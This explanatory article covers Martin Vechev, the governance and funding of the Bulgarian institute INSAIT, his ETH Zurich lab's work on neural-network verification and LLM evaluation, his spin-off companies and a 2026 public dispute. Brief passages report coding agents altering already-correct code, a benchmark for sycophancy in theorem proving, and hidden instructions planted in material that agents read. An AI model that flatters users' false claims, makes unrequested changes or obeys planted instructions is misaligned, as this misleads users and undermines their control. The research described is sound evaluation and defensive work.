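# Martin Vechev, INSAIT, and their ties to ETH Zurich's SRI Lab and LatticeFlow

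## Vechev's posts and how INSAIT is governed

Martin Vechev is a Bulgarian computer scientist and a full professor at ETH Zurich, where he heads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), which studies how to make programs and AI models dependable. He also founded INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, which is part of Sofia University. The Bulgarian state funds INSAIT, and Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, helped set it up. Vechev has co-founded several companies, including LatticeFlow, which builds tools for making AI models reliable. In October 2024, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow released COMPL-AI, a test suite based on the European Union's AI law. Because Vechev connects all three organisations, it matters what he can decide at INSAIT and who can overrule him.

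### Career

Vechev grew up in Sofia, attended its High School of Mathematics and took his first degree at Simon Fraser University in Canada. According to his *About me*, he worked on his Cambridge doctorate from 2003 to 2008 and was a research staff member at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011, so he joined IBM before finishing the degree. He moved to ETH Zurich in 2012.

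Vechev's original field is programming languages, and much of his later work on AI grew out of it. His group created Silq, a high-level language for quantum computers. In 2019 he won the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award, given by the Association for Computing Machinery's programming-languages group. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, has funded him twice, first for work on machine learning applied to code and later for work on safe and trustworthy AI. According to INSAIT's biography, *Prof. Martin Vechev*, he is the only Bulgarian scientist with two ERC grants.

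The Swiss business federation economiesuisse credits Vechev's ties to leading AI institutes with bringing together the know-how and money to launch the institute in Bulgaria (*INSAIT*, 2022).

### Founding

Vechev presented the idea in April 2019 at an event organised by the Bulgarian Minister of Education and Science. According to *New AI partnership between Switzerland and Bulgaria*, an article by SwissCore, the Swiss contact office for European research in Brussels, he then spent almost three years working on it with the Bulgarian government and Olivier Küttel, who handled international affairs for EPFL's president.

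The Bulgarian Council of Ministers took the first legal step on 18 February 2021, when it adopted decree No. 56, Министерски съвет's *Постановление № 56 от 18 февруари 2021 г* (2021). The decree has a single article of two paragraphs. The first opens an institute for computer science research within Sofia University. The second provides that the institute will work with internationally established researchers, who may take part in its governing bodies if the university's Academic Council so decides. This provision allows a professor who works in Zurich to chair a board in Sofia, and it leaves that decision to the university rather than a ministry. The decree does not mention Vechev, the Swiss universities or artificial intelligence.

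An international agreement between Bulgaria, ETH Zurich and EPFL followed. The Bulgarian parliament ratified it on 8 September 2021, and INSAIT held its launch in Sofia on 11 April 2022. INSAIT's published programme for the day lists Vechev right after prime minister Kiril Petkov, with the title "Architect of INSAIT".

Judging by descriptions from that year, the agreement requires little of the two Swiss universities as institutions. SwissCore wrote mostly about individual professors, who can choose to teach in Sofia, supervise a doctoral student there or start a project with Bulgarian partners. Several of them sit on INSAIT's boards. SwissCore's account doesn't mention ETH Zurich or EPFL running the institute or posting staff to it. Economiesuisse listed the funders as the Bulgarian government, technology companies and Bulgarian entrepreneurs, not the Swiss universities. The Swiss contribution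 is mainly reputation and professors' time, so Swiss influence on INSAIT comes through individuals, above all Vechev.

### Legal form and money

INSAIT describes itself on its *Governance* page as a special unit of Sofia University with its own regulations, which the university's Academic Council approved. No clause in the decree makes INSAIT a legal person, so it is legally part of the university. In practice it has more freedom than an ordinary department. SwissCore reported an "independent status" that gives it some control over working conditions, with salaries close to those of leading institutions abroad. It also has a tenure track, in which young professors get five to seven years to build a research group before a scientific evaluation decides whether they get a permanent post. The plan in 2022 was for about 300 employees, with 25 to 30 professors and researchers and the rest doctoral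 students, postdocs and junior researchers.

The Bulgarian state committed about 166 million leva, or EUR 85.1 million, for the ten years from 2021 to 2030. *Държавата ще има свой представител в надзорния съвет на INSAIT* (Панайотова, 2026) gives the official figure for payments from 2021 to 2025 as EUR 28.56 million, about a third of the commitment. The state paid an average of EUR 5.7 million a year over that period and would have to pay about EUR 11.3 million a year from 2026 to 2030 to meet its commitment.

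Vechev and Borislav Petrov, INSAIT's executive director, say that the institute has spent EUR 15 million of state money and attracted more than EUR 65 million in investment and donations (Калоферов, 2026, *Мартин Вечев и Борислав Петров отхвърлят обвиненията срещу INSAIT*). The second sum combines investment and donations, so it does not show how much donors have given.

In 2022 economiesuisse described the government's share as an endowment fund, which normally means capital that the donor hands over at the start so the recipient can plan without asking again. The payments since then look more like ordinary budget support. If so, INSAIT depends on the goodwill of each government that draws up a budget, and a ten-year promise protects it less than it appears to.

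INSAIT has had private donors from the start. Google promised $3 million over three years in cloud computing and access to its specialised AI chips, and Bulgarian entrepreneurs pledged more than $7 million. The software company VMware gave $1.5 million in 2022, Amazon gave $1 million in 2023, and Google added $1 million for scholarships in 2024. INSAIT also thanks DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and SiteGround, a Bulgarian web-hosting company. Since 2023 a separate body, the INSAIT Research and Education Foundation, has collected donations for the institute.

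### The two boards

A Supervisory Board governs INSAIT, which also has an Advisory Board. All nine members are scientists, and most hold chairs at universities outside Bulgaria.

| Member | Board | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Vechev | Supervisory (chair) | Professor, ETH Zurich | Programming languages and AI |
| Srdjan Capkun | Supervisory | Professor, ETH Zurich | Computer security |
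| Eran Yahav | Supervisory | Professor, Technion, Israel | Programming languages and machine learning |
| James Larus | Supervisory | Former head of computer science, EPFL | Computer systems |
| Andreas Krause | Advisory | Professor, ETH Zurich, and director of the ETH AI Center | Machine learning |
| Slav Petrov | Advisory | Vice president for research, Google DeepMind | Language processing |
| Thomas Henzinger | Advisory | Former president, IST Austria | Verification and theory |
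| Virginia Vassilevska Williams | Advisory | Professor, MIT | Theory and algorithms |
| Greg Morrisett | Advisory | Dean, Cornell Tech | Programming languages |

Two of the Supervisory Board's four members, Vechev and Capkun, are computer science colleagues at ETH Zurich. Yahav has written papers with Vechev, including a 2014 paper on completing code with statistical language models. Larus comes from INSAIT's other Swiss partner. The board has had no representative of the Bulgarian state, and nobody on it has a chair at Sofia University as their main position.

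Krause is the Advisory Board's tie to Zurich. He published with Vechev in 2015 on predicting properties of programs from large collections of code. Slav Petrov's employer is a donor to the institute. The board has changed since the launch, when it included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. INSAIT also once listed the roboticist Daniela Rus and the network researcher Jennifer Rexford among its board members. All three work at American universities, so the boards now lean more towards Europe than before.

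Ties of this kind are common in academia, because fields are small and anyone eminent enough to judge a research institute has probably met or worked with its founder. Still, some members' interests are close to Vechev's. Four of the nine, counting him, work on programming languages or on verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

### Director and chair

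Vechev has used three titles at INSAIT. "Founder and architect" refers to his role in designing the institute and is not an office. As Scientific Director he leads the research, while Borislav Petrov manages the institute. As chair of the Supervisory Board he presides over the body that is supposed to oversee both of them. INSAIT's governance page lists the Supervisory Board, the Executive Director and the Advisory Board as its organs, with no separate entry for a scientific director, so his firmest formal position seems to be the chair. His power as chair depends on rules about who appoints the members, whether the chair has a casting vote, and when he must recuse himself. Those rules are a matter for the institute's regulations, and therefore ultimately for the Academic Council.

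The Bulgarian press tends not to distinguish between INSAIT's director and its chairman. Панайотова calls Vechev the director, while Mediapool's *NSAIT* (2026) calls him the chairman.

A supervisory board is meant to ask the people who run an organisation awkward questions, such as why they hired one candidate over another, whether a research programme is worth its cost, or whether the director should have another term. If the director also chairs the board, he helps decide whether those questions are raised. German law bars anyone from sitting on a stock corporation's supervisory and management boards at the same time. A university institute in Sofia is under no such rule, but the reason for the rule applies there too. The problem is somewhat reduced because Vechev's double role covers the science, while Petrov handles day-to-day management.

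Bulgaria's changes of government are still a serious argument for this arrangement. INSAIT opened under Petkov. By December 2026 Rumen Radev was prime minister, and Rossen Jeliazkov and a caretaker cabinet had held office in between. An institute that depends on yearly transfers from such a succession of governments has reason to fear that a minister will one day want a say in appointments. Academics with secure jobs abroad can refuse, and a chair who drew up the original plan can hold the institute to it as governments change.

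Recruitment is the other argument for putting a scientist in charge. SwissCore noted that only 2% of ERC grants under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ended in 2020, went to Eastern European countries, and that nearly 30,000 people leave Bulgaria each year. A strong researcher with offers elsewhere will want to know who will judge the work, and a respected scientist is more reassuring than a ministry. INSAIT has had some success in recruiting. BTA's *World Renowned Information Security Expert Prof. David Basin Joins INSAIT* reported that Basin, a former dean at ETH Zurich, had agreed to lead a new information security department and spend a significant part of his time in Sofia. INSAIT's *Current Faculty* page lists Marc Pollefeys, a robotics professor at ETH Zurich, as affiliated faculty. But both men come from Vechev's own university, so they are good evidence that he can attract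 people he already knows and weaker evidence that the governance model attracts anyone else.

The double role can be criticised even if nobody has behaved badly. If Vechev steps aside whenever the Supervisory Board discusses his work as Scientific Director, the people left to judge it are a colleague from his own university, a co-author and a professor from the partner university in Lausanne. They may well be strict with him, but an outsider cannot tell. The same difficulty would arise over any dealings between INSAIT and a company Vechev co-founded, because he would have an interest on both sides and the board would have to decide without its chair.

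Critics in the Bulgarian IT industry mainly complain that INSAIT lacks transparency. In Mediapool's *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026), Dobroslav Dimitrov of the industry association BRAIT criticized the way the institute works as opaque. Vechev answered that INSAIT is a public institute and that every euro it spends is subject to financial control. That answers part of the objection. Auditors can establish whether spending was lawful and properly documented, but they do not normally assess whether a line of research deserved the money or whether the best candidate got the job. At INSAIT, the board that Vechev chairs is responsible for those judgments.

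On 2 December 2026, when prosecutors were already checking the institute (Mediapool's *Румен Радев видя тенденциозна атака на ГЕРБ срещу INSAIT* (2026)), three ministers announced that the state would get a representative on the Supervisory Board and that INSAIT's financial accounts would become public. Ivan Vasilev, the minister for e-government, said the seat would help communication and make the management more transparent. Deputy prime minister Alexander Pulev spoke of a larger role for the state in several of the institute's governing structures, according to Mediapool's *Държавата вкарва свой представител в INSAIT* (2026).

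If the present four members stay, the new member will have one vote in five. The new member could see the papers and ask questions at meetings, but could not outvote the scientists. Vechev would keep both posts. Published accounts may matter more, because they let outsiders check the spending without giving a minister any say over whom the institute hires.

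## What the SRI Lab means by trustworthy AI, and what INSAIT took from it

Vechev leads both INSAIT's research and the SRI Lab in Zurich, so the institute's agenda probably has its origins in the lab. Researchers at the lab use "trustworthy" in a fairly narrow sense. They define a property that a model should have, precisely enough for a computer to check, and then check whether the model has it. This check was usually a mathematical proof for the image classifiers of the late 2010s, but is usually a test for large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots.

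### Treating a network as a program

A trained neural network is a fixed list of arithmetic steps. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network is therefore a long but simple program without loops. Programming-language researchers had spent decades proving facts about much more complicated programs. One of their main tools was abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of values instead of single values, so one calculation covers every possible run.

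Vechev's group applied this tool to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Testing cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible alterations. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten 8 in which an attacker may brighten 84 pixels, each by its own small amount, giving more than 10^1154 possible images. The group wanted certified robustness, a proof that the network's answer stays the same for all of these images.

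AI2 represents each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel and encloses all the permitted images in a single geometric shape. It then calculates how each layer of the network changes that shape. If every point in the final shape corresponds to the answer "8", the network classifies every brightened image as an 8.

The shape always includes every real possibility, so a successful proof is reliable. A failed proof is inconclusive because the shape can be larger than necessary, and the wrong answers in the final shape may come from real images or only from the extra space around them.

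Tighter shapes leave less surplus space but take longer to compute. A box gives each quantity its own lower and upper limit. A zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides, can also represent two quantities rising and falling together, and a general polyhedron is tighter still. In the paper's example with four input points, the box contains nine whole-number points, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. ReLU adds more surplus space because AI2 cuts the shape where a neuron's value crosses zero, processes the two pieces separately and draws a new shape around both results.

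AI2 used zonotopes to prove robustness properties for image classifiers with 53,000 neurons. On smaller networks of at least 1,200 neurons, it took minutes, while Reluplex, an earlier tool based on logical constraints, took hours. The experiments used only ten images from each of two datasets and six strengths of brightening, too few to show how often the method would work. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) credits AI2 with the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks.

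### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The task is to prove that y is always greater than 0.1. The table compares a calculation that uses only intervals with one that tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs.

| Quantity | Intervals only | Keeping the relations |
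|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | x1 + x2 |
| h2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | x1 − x2 |
| y | 0 to 0.8 | 2·x2, so 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Proof that y > 0.1 | Fails | Succeeds |

The interval calculation gets a lower limit of 0 by subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1. But h1 is 0.5 only when x1 is 0.4, and h2 is 0.5 only when x1 is 0.6, so no single input produces both. If the calculation keeps the relations, x1 cancels out and this impossible case disappears.

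*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) built this idea into a tool called DeepPoly. For every neuron, it stores an interval and two linear formulas over earlier neurons, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. To bound the output, it replaces each neuron in the output's formula with that neuron's own formula, working backwards until only the inputs remain, and only then puts in numbers.

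In the example both sums are always positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The calculation gets harder if x2 can go up to 0.5. Then x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 0.5, and no single straight line matches ReLU over that range. As an upper limit DeepPoly takes the line that joins the two ends of the curve, which here gives h2 ≤ (5/6)(x1 − x2) + 1/12. Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ x1/6 + 11·x2/6 − 1/12.

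The right-hand side is smallest, about 0.167, when x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.1. That still proves y > 0.1. But the true minimum of y is 0.2, so DeepPoly would fail to prove y > 0.18 even though it is true.

DeepPoly uses either zero or the neuron's input as the lower limit, whichever leaves less surplus area. Using both would be more precise, but the number of formulas could then double with every neuron in a sum, which would make large networks impossible to analyse.

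On a medium-sized classifier of handwritten digits, with each pixel free to change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepPoly proved 69% of the robustness properties, while DeepZ, the group's earlier zonotope tool, proved 46%. DeepPoly was also up to four times faster on that network. The largest network in the study had 88,500 hidden neurons. The group also proved robustness to image rotation for the first time, by splitting the range of angles into small pieces and checking each one.

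### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Ordinary training does not make a network easy to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares methods that do, known as certified training. The goal is to minimise the worst error that any permitted change to an input can cause. Adversarial training approximates that worst case by searching for a damaging change, so it may miss a worse one. Basic certified training uses abstract interpretation to compute an upper limit on the error and then reduces that limit.

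The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The permitted change is measured in units of 1/255, the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

| Training method | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
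|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 91.27% | Not reported |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.67% | About 0% |
| Best certified method | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| Best certified method | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% |

Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 12 percentage points at the smaller permitted change and by 37 at the larger one. Few companies would accept that for a product unless a mistake were very expensive. The adversarially trained network withstood the attacks on 72.41% of images, so its near-zero figure does not mean that it is easy to fool. However, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

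Training works best with intervals, the least precise abstraction. Tighter abstractions give more accurate limits but make the error change abruptly as the weights change, which makes training harder. The most successful recent methods train on an estimate that is not a guaranteed upper limit, and a separate verifier produces the proof after training.

Mao and colleagues also found that earlier papers had overstated the advantage of new methods by comparing them with poorly tuned old ones. In the published results at 2/255, the best method led plain interval training by 10.4 points of certified accuracy. When both were carefully tuned, the lead shrank to 8.4 points.

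### How far proofs reach in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition gives a good idea of what verification tools can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, none from ETH Zurich or INSAIT. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In some of its test cases, only one pixel was allowed to change.

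The competition's transformers were far smaller. The transformer is the network design behind modern LLMs. The two dedicated transformer classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them had removed layers and other components to make them easier to verify. The competition also included a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but no LLM. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition took place again in 2026, in Lisbon.

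DeepPoly now runs on much larger networks. Its first author, Gagandeep Singh, has moved to the University of Illinois and co-wrote *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system called Scepter. Much of the analysis depends only on how a network's neurons connect, so Scepter does that part once and reuses the result for different inputs and even different weights. It completed DeepPoly's analysis on a network with 13.6 million neurons, while the other DeepPoly tools in the comparison handled at most about 968,000. A completed analysis can still fail to prove robustness, because the limits may be too loose.

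Transformers are hard to verify for reasons beyond their size. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, which produces a curved surface that is hard to enclose between flat planes. Vechev's group worked on this problem early, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites the group's paper *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) wrote that transformer verification was still at "a very early stage". They tested their method on ten models that classify the sentiment of short texts, including TinyBERT, a smaller version of an older language model.

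For language, it is often unclear what to prove, and faster computers will not solve that problem. With an image, "every pixel changes by at most 0.01" defines a set of inputs that should all get the same answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no adequate mathematical model yet of the ways to reword a question without changing its meaning, and that abstract interpretation still works only for small networks. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Even then, a proof of one property would not show that a chatbot is honest or that the code it writes is secure.

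### From proof to measurement

The lab's publications changed accordingly. Its list of papers from 2018 to 2021, *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, is almost entirely about attacks, robustness and certification. The lab's current home page emphasizes LLMs, including their security, privacy and reliable evaluation, and mentions certification further down. According to his SRI Lab profile, the researcher who led the certification work for two years also moved to LLMs later, working on how they generate text and on detecting whether test questions had leaked into their training data.

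Privacy was one of the first subjects. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether LLMs could infer personal facts that people had not stated outright. They gave models comments from real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. Removing names and addresses from a text therefore protects privacy less than it seems to, because a model can still infer personal facts from a turn of phrase or a mention of a local custom.

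BaxBench (2025) measures the security of code that LLMs write, using 392 tasks in which a model has to build the server side of a web application. The researchers tested whether each program worked and then attacked it with real exploits. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original study, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. These results are for models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to those of late 2026, but the design is still useful because it checks whether working code is also secure.

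MathArena, also from 2025, tests mathematical reasoning on problems from newly held competitions, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training.

A successful exploit in these benchmarks proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives every exploit may still have a flaw nobody tested for. DeepPoly has the opposite weakness, since it can prove that a network has a property, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the network lacks it. Benchmarks can cover much broader properties than proofs can, but they give no guarantee.

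The lab still works on provable guarantees. The dblp bibliography *Martin T. Vechev* lists a 2025 paper on type-constrained code generation, which makes LLMs follow a programming language's rules about which kinds of data an operation accepts. Guarantees are still possible for code because, unlike ordinary prose, it has exact rules of this kind.

The newest papers continue the lab's work on measurement. AutoBaxBuilder, which the lab presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automatically builds security benchmarks like BaxBench, whose tasks experts would otherwise have to spend time writing. BrokenMath, from the same conference, tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false claim, in theorem proving. In March 2026 the lab also reported that coding agents, LLM programs that edit software by themselves, tried more than half the time to "fix" code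 that was already correct.

### How much of this reached INSAIT

INSAIT's research area *Secure and Trustworthy AI* has almost the same name as the lab's main theme, and four of the five topics it describes also appear on the lab's home page. INSAIT has a separate area called Regulatory AI Compliance, the subject of its later work with the lab on COMPL-AI.

| Topic | SRI Lab | INSAIT |
|---|---|---|
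| Robustness and certification | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy, including training on data that stays with its owners | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes, through certification | Yes, partly through certification |
| Watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI output | Yes | Yes |
| AI regulation | Yes | Yes, as a separate area |
| Checking facts in LLM output | Not listed | Yes |

Most of these matches are weak evidence of influence, because privacy, fairness and robustness are standard subjects that an AI institute with a different founder would probably have chosen too. Certification is better evidence because far fewer groups work on it. INSAIT proposes using it to reduce bias, an approach Vechev's group took in a 2020 paper on certified fairness, two years before the institute launched.

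*CTBENCH* is firmer evidence, because it lists Yuhao Mao and Vechev at ETH Zurich and Stefan Balauca at INSAIT. Its subject is certified training, which Vechev's group had studied since 2018. Balauca is also the first author of a 2025 paper on the same subject with Mao, Vechev and three others. The lab's ideas and methods therefore reached Sofia through joint work, though a few papers cannot show how much of the institute works this way.

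BgGPT, INSAIT's LLM for Bulgarian, owes little to the SRI Lab's work on proofs or security. INSAIT made it by training existing open models further on Bulgarian text. The model is useful to a small country whose language gets little attention from large AI companies, and it fits what the government that funds the institute expects. MamayLM, a similar model for Ukrainian, was a joint project with ETH Zurich, so it is evidence of close ties. But INSAIT had already built BgGPT by then, and it probably passed some of its know-how to Zurich.

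Computer vision and robotics, two of INSAIT's strengths, are even harder to trace to Vechev's lab. The SRI Lab has used images mainly as test cases for robustness, and robotics is not among its listed subjects. In 2026 INSAIT added units for cryptography and drug discovery, which are not on the lab's list either. These choices suggest that Vechev did not want INSAIT to be a second SRI Lab.

ETH Zurich as a whole has had a wider influence on INSAIT than Vechev's own group has. Pollefeys and Basin, ETH's two professors at INSAIT, work in their own research fields. INSAIT's *Prof. David Basin* presents Basin's new security group as a contribution to "secure and trustworthy AI", so at INSAIT the phrase now covers work well outside the SRI Lab's programme.

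## From research to companies: DeepCode, LatticeFlow and the dispute over INSAIT

Before Vechev's group turned to robustness proofs, it was using machine learning to find patterns in large amounts of existing code. That research led to DeepCode, which a larger security company bought in 2020. The group's work on reliable AI models led to LatticeFlow. Both companies came out of ETH Zurich before INSAIT opened. The dispute of late 2026 is about newer companies with ties to INSAIT itself.

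### Learning from other people's code

Programmers tend to solve the same small problems in the same way, using the same names. A loop counter is usually called *i*, and a variable that holds the size of a list is often called *len*. Veselin Raychev, Vechev and Andreas Krause used this regularity in *Predicting Program Properties from "Big Code"* (2015). Their tool, JSNice, restores readable names to JavaScript programs whose developers have shortened every name to a letter or two to make web pages load faster.

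JSNice turns a program into a graph. Each variable is a point, and a line between two points records how the code uses them together, for instance that it checks whether one is smaller than the other. Some points have names that never change, such as *length*, which belongs to JavaScript itself. For each combination of two names and a relation, the model stores a weight, which it learns from code with its original names intact. A proposed set of names gets a score, the sum of the weights on all the lines, and its probability is

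P(names | program) = exp(score) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible sets add up to 1. Statisticians call this a conditional random field. Z is the same for every set of names, so JSNice can look for the highest score without calculating it.

Suppose a program stores the length of a list in *b* and then counts up with *a* while *a* is smaller than *b*. The weights below are invented.

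| Names for a and b | Weight for "b holds a length" | Weight for "a is smaller than b" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, length | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| i, len | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If the model used only where *b* gets its value, it would choose *length*. The loop changes the choice to *len*, because programmers compare *i* with *len* more often than with *length*. A real program has too many combinations of names to try, so JSNice changes a few names at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score, which means it can miss the best set.

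The researchers trained JSNice on more than 10,000 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. It recovered the original name in 63% of cases, compared with about 54% when it predicted each name separately. It also predicted variables' types, such as number or text, and 81% of those predictions were correct. The 63% figure probably understates its usefulness, because a name that differs from the original, such as *size* instead of *len*, may help a reader just as much.

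### DeepCode

Raychev, Vechev and Boris Paskalev founded DeepCode in 2016 to apply this kind of learning to finding bugs. A bug finder is harder to get right than a naming tool, because a badly chosen variable name does no damage, while programmers soon stop reading warnings if too many are false.

Two papers that DeepCode's founders co-wrote explain how a program can learn what a bug looks like. *Inferring Crypto API Rules from Code Changes* (2018) starts from corrections that programmers have made. If many unrelated projects replace one encryption setting with another, the old setting is probably unsafe. The method discards the more than 99% of changes that only tidy up the code, then groups the remaining changes by similarity. The researchers drew 13 security rules from these groups, including some that existing checkers lacked.

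*Scalable Taint Specification Inference with Big Code* (2019) deals with attacks in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command. To detect them, a checker needs a list of the functions that bring in outside data, those that make it safe, and those that are dangerous if they receive it. Writing that list by hand takes years. The researchers labelled the roles of fewer than 60 functions and inferred almost 7,000 more roles from the way data moves through many Python programs. The checker then flagged more than 20,000 possible violations in open-source projects, 97% of which it could not have found without the inferred roles. However, the researchers estimated that only 67% of these roles were correct, so some of the warnings were certainly false.

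DeepCode sold this as an online service that reviewed a customer's code and pointed to similar fixes in other projects. It raised $4 million in 2019. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought the company for an undisclosed price in September 2020. Snyk built its code checker, Snyk Code, on DeepCode's technology.

### LatticeFlow

Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik, researchers from ETH Zurich, founded LatticeFlow in 2020 with Vechev and Krause. Krause also sits on INSAIT's Advisory Board, so two of the company's four founders hold positions at the institute. LatticeFlow announced its first funding, $2.8 million, in January 2021 and raised another $12 million in 2022.

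The company grew out of the same concern as the SRI Lab's work on certified robustness, but its first product focused more on finding failures than on proofs. It searched for groups of images on which a customer's model kept failing, and for faults in the data behind the failures, such as wrong labels. A model's overall accuracy can hide such a group. If a model is right on 98% of daytime images but only 50% of night-time ones, and 2% of the test images show night scenes, its overall accuracy is still 97%. The night-time errors would matter to a railway company that relies on the model to spot damaged track at night.

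This is a more practical goal than certification, since few companies need a proof covering every possible change to one picture's brightness. But like any test, a search for failures can miss some of them.

LatticeFlow later moved into AI governance, the rules and checks that organisations apply to their AI systems. Its work on COMPL-AI in 2024 was part of that move, and by 2026 governance was its main business. It now sells technical evaluations that customers can use as evidence when a regulator or their own risk department asks about a model. The EU AI Act creates demand for such evidence, so LatticeFlow has a commercial interest in how people translate the law into tests.

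LatticeFlow also has an office in Sofia, where it can hire from the same pool of engineers as INSAIT. But INSAIT cannot have been the source of LatticeFlow's original technology, because the company had investors a month before the Bulgarian government adopted the decree that opened the institute. Snyk already owned DeepCode by then.

### Vechev's other companies

Vechev has co-founded at least four more companies. ChainSecurity, founded in 2017, checks smart contracts, programs that move money on a blockchain. NetFabric works on computer networks. Invariant Labs protected AI agents against attacks such as instructions hidden in the material they read. Snyk bought it in 2025, its second purchase of a company Vechev had co-founded. LogicStar, founded in 2024, builds software that automatically finds and repairs bugs. It raised $3 million in early 2025, and Paskalev, who ran DeepCode, runs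 it. Most of these companies sell some form of automatic checking, which Vechev has worked on since his years in programming-language research.

### Spin-offs of INSAIT and the ownership of inventions

LogicStar differs from the earlier companies because INSAIT has presented it as a joint spin-off with ETH Zurich. INSAIT's first spin-off was Martian Lawyers Club, a London company that uses generative AI in computer games. These two matter most to the argument about public money because both appeared after the Bulgarian state began funding the institute.

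Universities use "spin-off" both for companies that license a patent and for companies whose founders only trained there, so the term does not establish who owns the technology. Anyone may build on the ideas in a published paper unless a patent covers them, and an open-source licence may also let a company use the code. A company can therefore depend heavily on an institute's research without owing it anything.

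Swiss federal law gives ETH Zurich the rights to inventions that its employees make in their work, and the university can license them to a spin-off. Under Bulgarian law, unless a contract provides otherwise, the employer owns the copyright in software that an employee writes as part of the job and has the first claim to a patent on an employee's invention. At INSAIT that employer would normally be Sofia University, because the institute is not a legal person.

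Doctoral students complicate this because a student who lives on a scholarship may not be an employee, in which case the university needs a separate agreement to own the student's work. Joint projects do too, since a program written partly in Zurich and partly in Sofia has two possible owners. For LogicStar, the answer depends on what ETH Zurich and Sofia University agreed, and on whether the company uses any protected work from Sofia. Vechev would also have a conflict of interest in any such agreement, as LogicStar's co-founder and INSAIT's chair.

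### The dispute of November and December 2026

Complaints about INSAIT had been building for some time. Dobroslav Dimitrov, a technology entrepreneur and a leading figure in the employers' association BRAIT, says that several industry groups took their concerns to Tomislav Donchev, then innovation minister, almost two years earlier. The public quarrel began in November 2026. According to Явор Николов's *INSAIT не е виновен за нищо, но държавата ще го надзирава по-добре* (2026), Nikolay Raychev, a computer science professor, published a series of posts questioning the technical value of the institute's work. He is a different person from Veselin Raychev, who co-founded DeepCode.

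Dimitrov widened the argument from technology to money in an interview on 27 November, Калоян Константинов's *ДАНС трябва да влезе в INSAIT, 168 млн. потънаха безотчетно срещу едно нищо* (2026). He alleged that INSAIT operated without any transparency and had produced no significant result in five years. He said that Vechev and colleagues had started at least two companies, in Zurich and London, on the basis of INSAIT's state-funded work, and that Bulgaria had received neither a share in them nor any payment for the rights. He did not object to start-ups as such, but complained that there were no clear rules for giving the public a return on what it had paid for.

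In the interview, Dimitrov also called on DANS, Bulgaria's security agency, to investigate the institute, citing suspicions that some of its doctoral students had links to Chinese intelligence. Nobody has publicly established that these suspicions are true.

Dimitrov's figure of about 168 million leva already invested is hard to reconcile with the official ones. It is close to what the state promised for the whole decade, and three times what ministers say it had provided by the end of 2025.

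Vechev responded on social media, blaming the attacks on "cheap manipulators of public opinion, pseudo-experts and tricksters". On 30 November the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opened an inquiry on its own initiative, citing an interview with Dimitrov. Николай Киров (2026) reported in *Прокуратурата започва проверка на института INSAIT* that the supervising prosecutor had ordered the national police to look into the claims and report within two months, by the end of January 2027. The claims cover the use of state money, the companies in Switzerland and Britain, and INSAIT's work for public bodies such as the defence ministry and the national audit office. The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the authorities had announced no results by 6 December.

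Another claim concerns the private foundation that collects donations for the institute. According to the information before the prosecutors, 80% of INSAIT's management board also sit on the foundation's board. The figure cannot refer to the Supervisory Board alone, because that board has four members and 80% of four is not a whole number. Overlapping boards are common when a foundation supports only one institution, but here they mean that largely the same people may decide how to use both public and private money.

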